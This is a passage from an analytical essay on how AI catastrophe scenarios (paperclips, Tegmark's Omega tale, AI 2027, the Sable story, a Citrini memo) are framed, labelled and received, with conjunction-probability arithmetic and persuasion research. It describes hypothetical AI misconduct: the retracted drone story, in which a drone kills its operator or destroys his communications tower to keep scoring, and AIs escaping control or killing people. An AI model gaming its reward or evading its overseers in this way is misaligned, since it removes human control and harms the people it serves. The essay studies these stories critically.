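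So the reply still depends on a probability, but a smaller one will do. How small depends on the cost of the policy. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, r the share of that risk the policy would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the cost. On a simple reckoning, the policy is worth it when

p × r × L > C

Suppose people value avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, and that a research programme or a halt to AI development would each remove a tenth of the risk. If the research costs $10 billion, it is worth funding when the probability of catastrophe is above one in 10,000, whereas a halt that costs $10 trillion is worth it only when the probability is above 10%. Showing that the risk isn't negligible may therefore be enough to justify the research but not the halt.

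An author can't avoid the question of probability by making L larger, for example by counting all the people who might ever live. With a large enough L, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice, but people who want to build AI faster can make the same argument. Bostrom himself recommended building superintelligence soon because it could help to prevent other disasters. When the stakes are enormous on both sides, the only way to choose is to compare probabilities.

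The policy also has to be better than other uses of the same money and time. Garfinkel had doubts about the arguments but still thought AI was among the best things to work on, because he knew of no sure way to improve the long-term future and few people were trying to do it through AI. Somebody who gives the stories little weight can therefore still find the case for safety research persuasive.

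Bostrom and Tegmark should give at least a rough probability for the catastrophe they want people to prevent, though not for details such as paperclips or cartoon films. Bostrom said there was no good ground for calling the chance of superintelligence in our lifetimes negligible, but that is only part of the estimate, because it leaves out how likely superintelligence is to go wrong. It may be enough to justify a modest research programme. Tegmark asked for a bigger sacrifice when he called for a six-month pause in 2023, and a probability described only as "non-negligible" was not enough to justify that.

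### Ten steps at 80%

The catastrophe is often much more likely than the story about it. Suppose a tale has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole tale is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. Its author could think every step likely as it came and still bet against the whole story at eight to one.

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of that exact sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Some steps may be details that the ending doesn't depend on. For example, if the Omegas' films flop, they can sell something else. If the ending depends on only four of the ten steps, and each still has an 80% chance given the others before it, the chance of the ending rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

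Other routes may lead to the same end. Tegmark gives several in his fourth chapter, including a corrupt chief executive, a government raid and an escape by Prometheus. If five independent routes each had a 10.7% chance of leading to a world ruled by a small group or a machine, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.893⁵, or about 43%.

The routes aren't fully independent, though, because all of them require somebody to build a superintelligence. If all five share their first three steps and only the other seven are independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds falls to about 35%. Adding more routes can't raise it above 0.8³, or about 51%, because they all fail if any shared step fails. A critic who wants to attack all of Tegmark's versions at once should therefore focus on the steps they share.

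Critics can misuse this calculation too, by ignoring how much the success of early steps can raise the chance of later ones. If you divide a trip to buy milk into ten steps and give each an 80% chance, the calculation gives only about an 11% chance of getting the milk. But once you have found the shop open and the milk on the shelf, the remaining steps are nearly certain. Ten steps have about a 60% chance of all happening if each has a 95% chance, and about a 90% chance if each has a 99% chance. For most of the Omegas' steps, nobody has the data to say whether 80%, 95% or 99% is closest.

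## Whether a vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely

Every step an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, but readers may not see it that way. If detail makes an ending seem more likely, readers of Bostrom's and Tegmark's stories could take from them a forecast that neither man made. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly with stories unrelated to AI.

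### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14%, and the second group's averaged 0.47% (Tversky and Kahneman, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

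These answers can't both be right. Imagine 10,000 ways the year 1983 might go. If Russia invades Poland and relations break off in 47 of them, then relations break off in at least 47, and probably more, because they could also break off for other reasons. The first group's answer implies that they break off in only 14. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, or P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Psychologists call breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy.

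Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result from 245 students at the University of British Columbia. One group gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. Another group gave an average of 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in diplomatic relations 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%. But a forecaster who starts from the 40% and adjusts downward may not adjust far enough. Readers of the Omega story could easily make the same mistake. Once Prometheus exists, the films, the money and the elections follow fairly naturally, and a reader judging those steps may forget to ask how likely Prometheus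 was.

The experiment doesn't show which group was wrong, though. No student saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. Perhaps the students who read only about a flood hadn't thought of earthquakes, and their 2.2% was too low. In that case the more detailed version usefully reminded the other students that earthquakes can cause floods, and their 3.1% may have been closer to the truth. A defender of AI stories can say the same about a reader who has never considered how a company might take over the world. Once she has, she may be right to raise her estimate, but she would be wrong to think the Omegas' particular route more likely than a takeover by any route.

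The forecasters' estimate more than tripled but stayed under half of one percent. A story could raise a reader's estimate as much and still leave her thinking the outcome very unlikely.

### When the effect weakens

Tversky and Kahneman also tried hard to eliminate the fallacy. Their most famous problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, but 85% chose it.

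Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. So the researchers changed that description to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Asked which description they would bet $10 on, 56% of people chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same mistake.

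The fallacy is much less common when people estimate how many out of a hundred fit each description. Some psychologists think this is because "probable" has several meanings, and people who call the feminist bank teller more probable may partly mean that she makes more sense. That explanation works less well for the forecasters in Istanbul, because they chose from a scale of percentages.

A detail raises an estimate only if it fits the other details. In one problem, 58% of students wrongly thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, only 29% made the mistake. People rated a combination as less likely than either part when the two details clashed, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby.

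This suggests that the Omega tale and the paperclip story may affect readers in opposite ways. Tegmark gives each event a plausible cause, and that kind of detail raised estimates in these experiments. Paperclips clash with most people's idea of what a superintelligence would want, so the paperclip story may make human extinction seem less likely than a plainer description would. Steven Pinker's scorn for the story fits this guess, but it is only one reader's reaction.

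Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, which is roughly what Bostrom used paperclips for in 2003. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. They compared the added details to the ones that Pooh-Bah, an official in *The Mikado*, invents to give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

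### Imagining the result

A story may make an outcome seem more likely even without a plausible chain of causes. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than did students who imagined a Ford victory. Some students also had to explain the imagined victory, but explaining it made no further difference.

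Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about AI. The expert said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books have "wonderful stories" that make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

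Carroll's second experiment gave a less clear result. Ninety-three students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. If imagining success simply made success seem more likely, both predictions should have changed.

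Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and found that this strengthened their belief that it could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it, which suggests the effect isn't limited to questionnaire answers. But most people already know what an election, an arrest or a television is like. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so imagining one may affect belief differently.

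### The word "fiction"

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) tested whether a story influences readers less when they are told it is fiction. The first experiment used "Murder at the Mall", a true story adapted from a book about how people die, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some of the 97 students were told that it came from a newspaper, and others that it came from a fiction magazine and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. Afterwards they all estimated how often such stabbings happen and said how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The label made no reliable difference to their answers.

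The students' absorption in the story mattered more. Green and Brock call this transportation and measured it with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Students who were more absorbed thought violence was more common, whichever label they had seen. In the second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock asked readers to circle anything in the story that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about four things on average, and the less absorbed half circled more than ten. Absorption may have made readers less critical, or finding mistakes may have kept some of them from getting absorbed.

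In the third experiment, some of the 274 students read that the story was a doctor's dream. Even that label made no reliable difference. About a third of the students later got it wrong when asked whether the events had really happened. Across the experiments with this story, the most common mistake was to remember fiction as fact, and a label can have little effect on readers who have forgotten it.

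In the fourth experiment, which had 258 students, Green and Brock made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started. The story, which replaced the earlier one about a murder, was about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who each resist the temptation to eat the other. Only one of the 84 students in the fiction group got the label wrong when asked later, but the group was as persuaded as the nonfiction group. Readers of the story averaged 4.75 out of 7 on beliefs about loyalty and friendship that fitted it, compared with 4.50 for people who read an unrelated story or none.

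That is a difference of only a quarter of a point, and the label did sometimes matter. In the second experiment, students who correctly remembered that the murder story was nonfiction were more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients than those who remembered that it was fiction. In the first, the difference on violence went the other way, and fiction readers thought it was more common. Results that change direction like this may well be chance.

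Other researchers have found similar effects with different stories. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar had 186 people read either an unrelated story or one labeled as nonfiction, fiction or fake. "Fake" meant that the author had passed off invented events as true. The story changed beliefs under all three labels. The difference between the nonfiction and fake labels was larger among people who enjoy thinking hard. Appel and Maleckar also cite Appel and Richter (2007) as evidence that a story's influence may grow over time.

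These experiments apply better to the Omega story than to the paperclip story. Bostrom's 2003 version of the paperclip story is a sentence or two long and has no characters, so it gives a reader little to get absorbed in. Tegmark's Omega story has a full plot, and his later chapter adds characters such as the widower Steve. A reader who is enjoying the story may not look for the flaws in the Omegas' security.

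Still, labeling a story "fiction" is different from labeling it "not a prediction". "Fiction" means that the events didn't happen, which readers already know about a story set in the future. It doesn't indicate how likely the author thinks such events are. The footnote that Nautilus dropped from the Omega tale came closer to indicating this. A similar note might have more effect than the word "fiction", or readers might forget it just as easily.

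### Yudkowsky's warnings

Yudkowsky described the experiment with the Istanbul forecasters in a 2007 essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, and concluded that adding detail "can make an event seem more plausible" even though it makes the event less probable. He then asked readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions.

In another essay that year, he warned against treating fiction as evidence. He complained that when he tried to talk about advanced AI, people would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if a film could show what real machines would do. A scriptwriter chooses events because they make a good film, so their appearance in it is no evidence of how likely they are.

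Yudkowsky didn't follow his own advice in his 2021 debate with Christiano, where he added details such as everybody dying within three seconds. By his own rule, each added detail makes the prediction less likely to come true. He handled squiggles better, because a reader who doubts that the squiggles would be tiny can drop that detail and keep the rest of his argument.

Yudkowsky's warnings suggest that he wanted readers to judge the argument without being swayed by vivid details. They don't show that he or Bostrom used stories to mislead anybody, but they make it harder to claim that people in his circle couldn't have known how readers might take a story about paperclips.

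### Headlines, essays and a book talk

The largest experiments on AI used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about harms AI already causes, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

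In the first study, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, they raised ratings by 0.25 points on the same scale and 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the ten-point result could easily have been due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

For the capability question, people rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. This wording combines a forecast with a claim about possibility, so someone who decided only that AI *could* destroy humanity might have given a higher rating. Hoes and Gilardi later found the question unclear, and in subsequent studies they also asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. The main text of their article does not report an effect of the existential headlines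 on the perceived likelihood of existential harm. The results therefore show that readers found catastrophe more possible, without establishing that they also thought it more probable.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of a story. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages to read. One was from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were an argument by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk.

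Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario raised it no more than the other passages did. The experts found Russell's argument the most convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the reading, one wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

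This is weak evidence against the idea that vivid stories persuade readers. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect. His readers were also experts, who may be harder to persuade than a casual reader of *Life 3.0*. And he asked them how much they agreed with statements, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Kestin and Soares did ask for probabilities, at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then raised objections during a longer discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry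 on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower probability and none a higher one. If newcomers are easier to persuade, stories could matter most for people who first learn about the subject from them. But Soares mainly gave an argument rather than a story, and there was no comparison group that heard something else. Some people may also have felt they ought to agree with Soares, who helped write up the results.

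Vivid talk of extinction may also fail to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when messages are about things like losing a job. People can think a disaster is likely and still do nothing, so their inaction doesn't show how likely they think it is.

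None of these studies used the paperclip story or the Omega tale. A good test of the Omega tale would give some people the tale itself, others a plain list of the claims it makes, and others an article about something else. Everyone would estimate the chance that a small group will use AI to take control of most of the world's governments by 2050. If those who read the tale gave higher estimates than those who read the list, the storytelling would be responsible for the difference.

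The researchers would also need to ask readers whether they think Tegmark expects his story to happen. A reader might take it as his prediction and disbelieve it, or know that he was only asking a question and still come away more worried. For the paperclip story, the researchers could compare Bostrom's machine with the hospital AI. If readers thought the hospital AI was more likely to end in disaster, the paperclips would have made the danger seem smaller.

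## Later scenarios that said what they were, and how they were read

Readers could easily miss Tegmark's and Bostrom's comments on how to read their stories. Tegmark explained his timing in a footnote that Nautilus dropped, and Bostrom put his general warnings in a preface. If readers were confused because they missed these comments, a plainer label should prevent the confusion. Four later stories help to test this: an Air Force officer's account of a drone that killed its operator, the forecast AI 2027, Yudkowsky and Soares's tale of human extinction, and a research firm's account of an economic crisis in 2028.

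### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on the future of air combat. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported on two days of talks in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The nearly 70 speakers included Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations.

According to the Society's report, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Hamilton described "one simulated test" of a drone whose job was to destroy missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was what mattered, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and killed him. "It got its points by killing that threat," Hamilton said, as DroneXL (2023) quotes him. Next in his story, killing the operator lost the drone points,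 so it instead destroyed the communications tower he used to give it orders.

The story makes sense as arithmetic. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. An obedient drone scores 60. A drone that kills the operator first can destroy all ten sites and score 100. If its designers deduct 50 points for killing him, that plan scores only 50, but destroying the communications tower instead still scores 100 because they set no penalty for it.

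DroneXL reported on 1 June that this had happened in a recent US military simulation. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* also called it a test. Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Society had used the name first, in its heading for Hamilton's talk, "Is Skynet here already?", as Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023) points out.

There had been no simulation. By 3 June the Society was saying that Hamilton "misspoke", according to a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). The Society's correction, copied in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, describes a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, adding that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it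 to see that the outcome was plausible.

He was right that nobody needs a drone to see that the scoring rule is bad. But a real simulation would have been evidence that a machine can find the trick itself, whereas in a thought experiment the author finds it. A drone that never happens to fire at its operator during training never learns that doing so raises its score, so a bad rule can go a long time without causing any harm.

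The reporters who called the story a simulation did so because they believed its label, which was wrong. A correct label would probably have prevented most of the trouble, because the story was news only if the Air Force had watched the events happen.

### AI 2027 and its dates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, did want people to read its story as a forecast. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of the next few years that they called their "best guess". "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote, though they also said they were depicting one of many possible futures.

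In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that takes over the company's coding in early 2027. China steals a copy. The AI improves itself until, by the end of the year, it is far better than people at every mental task, and there are signs that its goals aren't the ones its makers intended. A committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down for a few months and barely manages to build an AI it can trust.

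Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the team, said in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, *50*) that they tried to describe what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. He thought they had given the AI's particular goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody below 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

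He also described a problem with always choosing the most likely event. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something really strange happens. The best guess for any one month is that nothing strange will happen. But AI 2027 covers 33 months between its publication and the end of 2027, and the chance of getting through them all without anything strange is 0.97³³, or about 37%. A story built from the safest guess for every month is therefore probably too normal. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics would then have made fun of them.

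The date caused the most trouble. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he saw an even chance of it arriving by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thinks things will move this fast. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

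The most likely date and the median can be quite far apart. Suppose a builder fitting your kitchen gives a 5% chance of finishing before June, 25% in June, 18% in July, 12% in August and 40% later. June is the most likely month, but there is only a 48% chance that he'll finish by the end of July, so his median is early August. If he calls the job "Kitchen June", he is naming it after the most likely month, even though there is a 75% chance that he won't finish in June.

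Kokotajlo also spoke more firmly than his median justified. He told the New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), that the team predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Only "or so" allowed for a later date, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that he expected such machines in 2027.

In the same article, Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said he was all for forecasts but that AI 2027 didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence". He may have been wrong, but he was judging it as the forecast it claimed to be.

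### The headlines

In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, according to The Independent. The team also released a new forecasting model that December. The Guardian's story about his revised estimate, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and Inc magazine's headline said he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, although almost everyone in the scenario is alive until 2030.

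AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in articles about the team's forecasts. Several articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several also compared the old most likely year with a new median or a figure from the new model, which made the change look bigger than it was. Going from 2027 to 2030 suggests a three-year shift, but Kokotajlo's median had moved two years, from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland told AXRP that their most likely year had moved only to about 2028 or 2029. Some articles also attributed Lifland's numbers on the new model's website to Kokotajlo.

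The newspapers were right to report a delay, since Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back. The team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

The articles came out after the team had already tried to fix the problem by labelling the scenario more clearly. On 22 November 2025, it added a paragraph near the top of AI 2027 saying that nobody on the team knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The paragraph didn't give the medians, so the only clear number for a journalist in a hurry to use was the year in the title.

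Lifland thinks the name "AI 2027" was one reason so many people fixed on the date. He was glad that many of them came away thinking AI could move quickly, but some took 2027 as an exact prediction, and others were annoyed to find that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

Some readers thought AI 2027 was more certain than its team did, but at least one made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 a sceptics' blog, The NESS (2026), called the story a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" and told readers that its purpose was "not necessarily" to make a hard prediction. The team had said it was aiming for accuracy and that the story was its best guess.

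### Marking their own work

Because AI 2027 contained numbers and dates, its authors could mark it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, they estimated that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. These are some of the results:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% by mid-year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
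| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June | It got there by October |
| It leads its rivals by three to nine months | Nought to two months |

The bug-fixing forecast was a bad miss. The best score was 72% when they wrote, and they expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. Other forecasters also guessed too high. In a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, whose results Epoch AI analysed with the team, respondents expected 88% by the end of the year and the real figure was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. A miss is weaker evidence about a forecaster's judgement if nearly everyone else missed too.

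The overall grade depends partly on how the team combined the results. Seven of its fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop those from dominating. Scoring the predictions individually gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the team also published.

AI 2027's qualitative predictions were harder to grade. It had said there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 excluded cases where users had encouraged the bad behaviour, and users had encouraged some of Grok's, so the team left open whether the prediction had failed. The team also admitted that some of the correct predictions had been easy, and that one described things that were already true when AI 2027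 was published.

The team used the 65% to lengthen the story's timeline and get new dates. In the story, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which is late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This makes the big assumption that the story gets the course of events right and only the speed wrong.

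Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note that raised the figure to about 75%, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some of the older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. That was reasonable for a measure of current speed, but it removed one of their worst misses. They also recorded new misses. In the story, China's government starts taking AI seriously in mid-2026 and pools the country's AI research, but they saw no sign of that.

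Outsiders found mistakes as well. A blogger called titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, checked the team's model of when AI would automate coding. Lifland told AXRP that they had found real problems and that the team had changed the model, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. One of the team's published graphs also showed the wrong curve. Measured against that curve, AI's progress on long coding tasks was at 66% of the predicted speed, but against a typical curve from the model it was at 104%. Tegmark didn't publish a model of when Prometheus would arrive, so nobody could find an error like that in the Omega tale.

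### The surprise in November

The next big error was in the other direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This happened five months earlier than in the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

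If the estimate of 1.7 is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.96², or about 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. This is only one forecast, and METR's own range was wide, but the team still wrote that the model had been wrong. It looked for reasons but reached no firm conclusion.

It also changed its forecast. Its authors all now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows AI development, there will be an AI in 2027 so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI will match or beat the top human experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

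Within a year, the story went from looking too fast to looking, on one measure, too slow. By November, it seemed premature to have written it off in January because its author had "delayed" doom. Declaring it vindicated now could seem just as premature by next summer.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR's report is evidence only about how well AI can automate AI research. Some people expect AI to get stuck after that because it will need data from other fields that it can't easily collect, and he points out that the report is not evidence against their view. This objection is much more useful than a complaint about the title because it identifies one step in the forecast and the evidence missing for it.

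He quotes the range of 35–65%, then immediately sums up the team's view as predicting "superintelligence in 2027", which shows that even a careful reader can restate a probability as an unqualified prediction.

### A story in which only the ending is a prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares tried a more precise label in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes the control of Galvanic, the company that built it. In the end nobody survives. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that they are predicting this ending, provided that somebody is allowed to build such a machine, but not the course of events that leads to it.

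They defend this by comparing it to predicting that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, which anyone can do even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They make a conditional claim about the ending and treat everything before it as detail.

That label is clear and fair, but it is hard for readers to apply. People know that ice melts because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen a superintelligence take over, so a reader who wants to know why the ending is so certain has to go back to the arguments in the rest of the book, and the story can't replace those arguments if they fail.

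Reviewers generally accepted that the story was an illustration. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten AI 2027 to make it more engaging, reviewed the book on his blog and found the story unconvincing because it relied on a sudden technical breakthrough. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine Asterisk, also thought that the book needed a sudden leap in ability and didn't do enough to defend it. Neither objected to Galvanic being fictional. If Garfinkel is right that gradual progress would bring smaller failures first, the ending may depend on the leap, and calling the path an illustration doesn't answer objections to that part of it.

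### A memo from June 2028

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* with the analyst Alap Shah. The memo is written as if looking back from June 2028. In this scenario, AI has done everything its supporters hoped, companies have used it to replace much of their office staff, and the people who lost their jobs have stopped spending. Unemployment is 10.2% and the US stock market has fallen 38% from its peak.

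The memo opens with a plain statement that it is a scenario and not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares in several of the companies it mentions fell, including American Express and DoorDash, and financial journalists partly blamed the memo. Investors were also worried about new US tariffs that day, so nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused.

Investors could have believed every word of the label and still sold. Suppose a share is worth $100 in normal times and would be worth $40 in a crisis like this one. An investor who gives the crisis a 2% chance should value the share at $98.80. If the memo makes her think of something she had overlooked, and she raises the chance to 7%, she should value it at $95.80, about 3% less, even though she still thinks the crisis is very unlikely.

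She might also have been swayed by a good story, as in the experiments where adding an earthquake made a flood seem more likely. The fall in the share price would look the same in both cases. Citrini gave no probability, so she couldn't check whether she had become more worried than Citrini was.

The memo also shows that precise numbers don't turn a story into a forecast. In the summer of 2028, anyone will be able to compare the actual unemployment rate with the memo's 10.2%. If the rate is 5%, Citrini can truthfully say that it never expected 10.2%.

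### What the labels could do

| Story | Label at first | How people took it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone | A simulated test | Reporters believed it, and it was false |
| AI 2027 | A best guess, aiming at accuracy | Some headlines made it a confident date, and one blog made it hardly a prediction |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Only the ending is a prediction | Reviewers mostly argued about a step on the way |
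| Citrini's memo | A scenario, not a prediction | Some investors apparently sold shares |

Labels seem to work best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Air Force had run a simulation. Hamilton settled that one by saying it hadn't. But readers can't learn from the label "scenario" or "best guess" how likely the writer thinks a story is. A best guess can have a 60% chance of being right, or a 2% chance if there are a hundred possibilities and the others are even less likely.

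A scenario's title affects how people read it more than its text does. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained their uncertainty several times in the text of *AI 2027*, and people still remembered the year. In July 2026 they tried again with *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments could delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that they added "Plan A" to its name because it is "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". However, they also put another year in the title. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the delay, but somebody who sees only the two titles could easily think that the team has pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

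Another way to stop readers from fixing on one future is to give them several. The Centre for Future Generations published a set of AI scenarios, each with more than one possible ending, and said it wasn't predicting a single outcome. AI 2027 had two endings partly because the team worried that a single ending would make it look more confident than it was, Lifland told AXRP. But nearly all the headlines were about the ending in which everyone dies.

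Plainer labels would have helped Bostrom and Tegmark a little. If Nautilus had kept Tegmark's footnote, fewer people would have thought he expected the Omegas to appear soon. They still wouldn't have known how likely he thought a takeover was, because he hadn't decided.

### What dates and probabilities are good for

Because Kokotajlo's team made precise predictions, newspapers mocked its dates, others criticized its model in detail, and the team had to publicly acknowledge its mistakes. Citrini avoided nearly all of this by declining to predict anything.

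In return, the team can learn how good its forecasting is. It found it had been too optimistic about benchmarks, too cautious about revenue, and badly wrong about how soon AI would speed up research. Other people can see this too and decide how much to trust its next forecast. Kokotajlo had already built up some trust this way with a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. He correctly predicted limits on AI chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million, though he also predicted many things that didn't happen.

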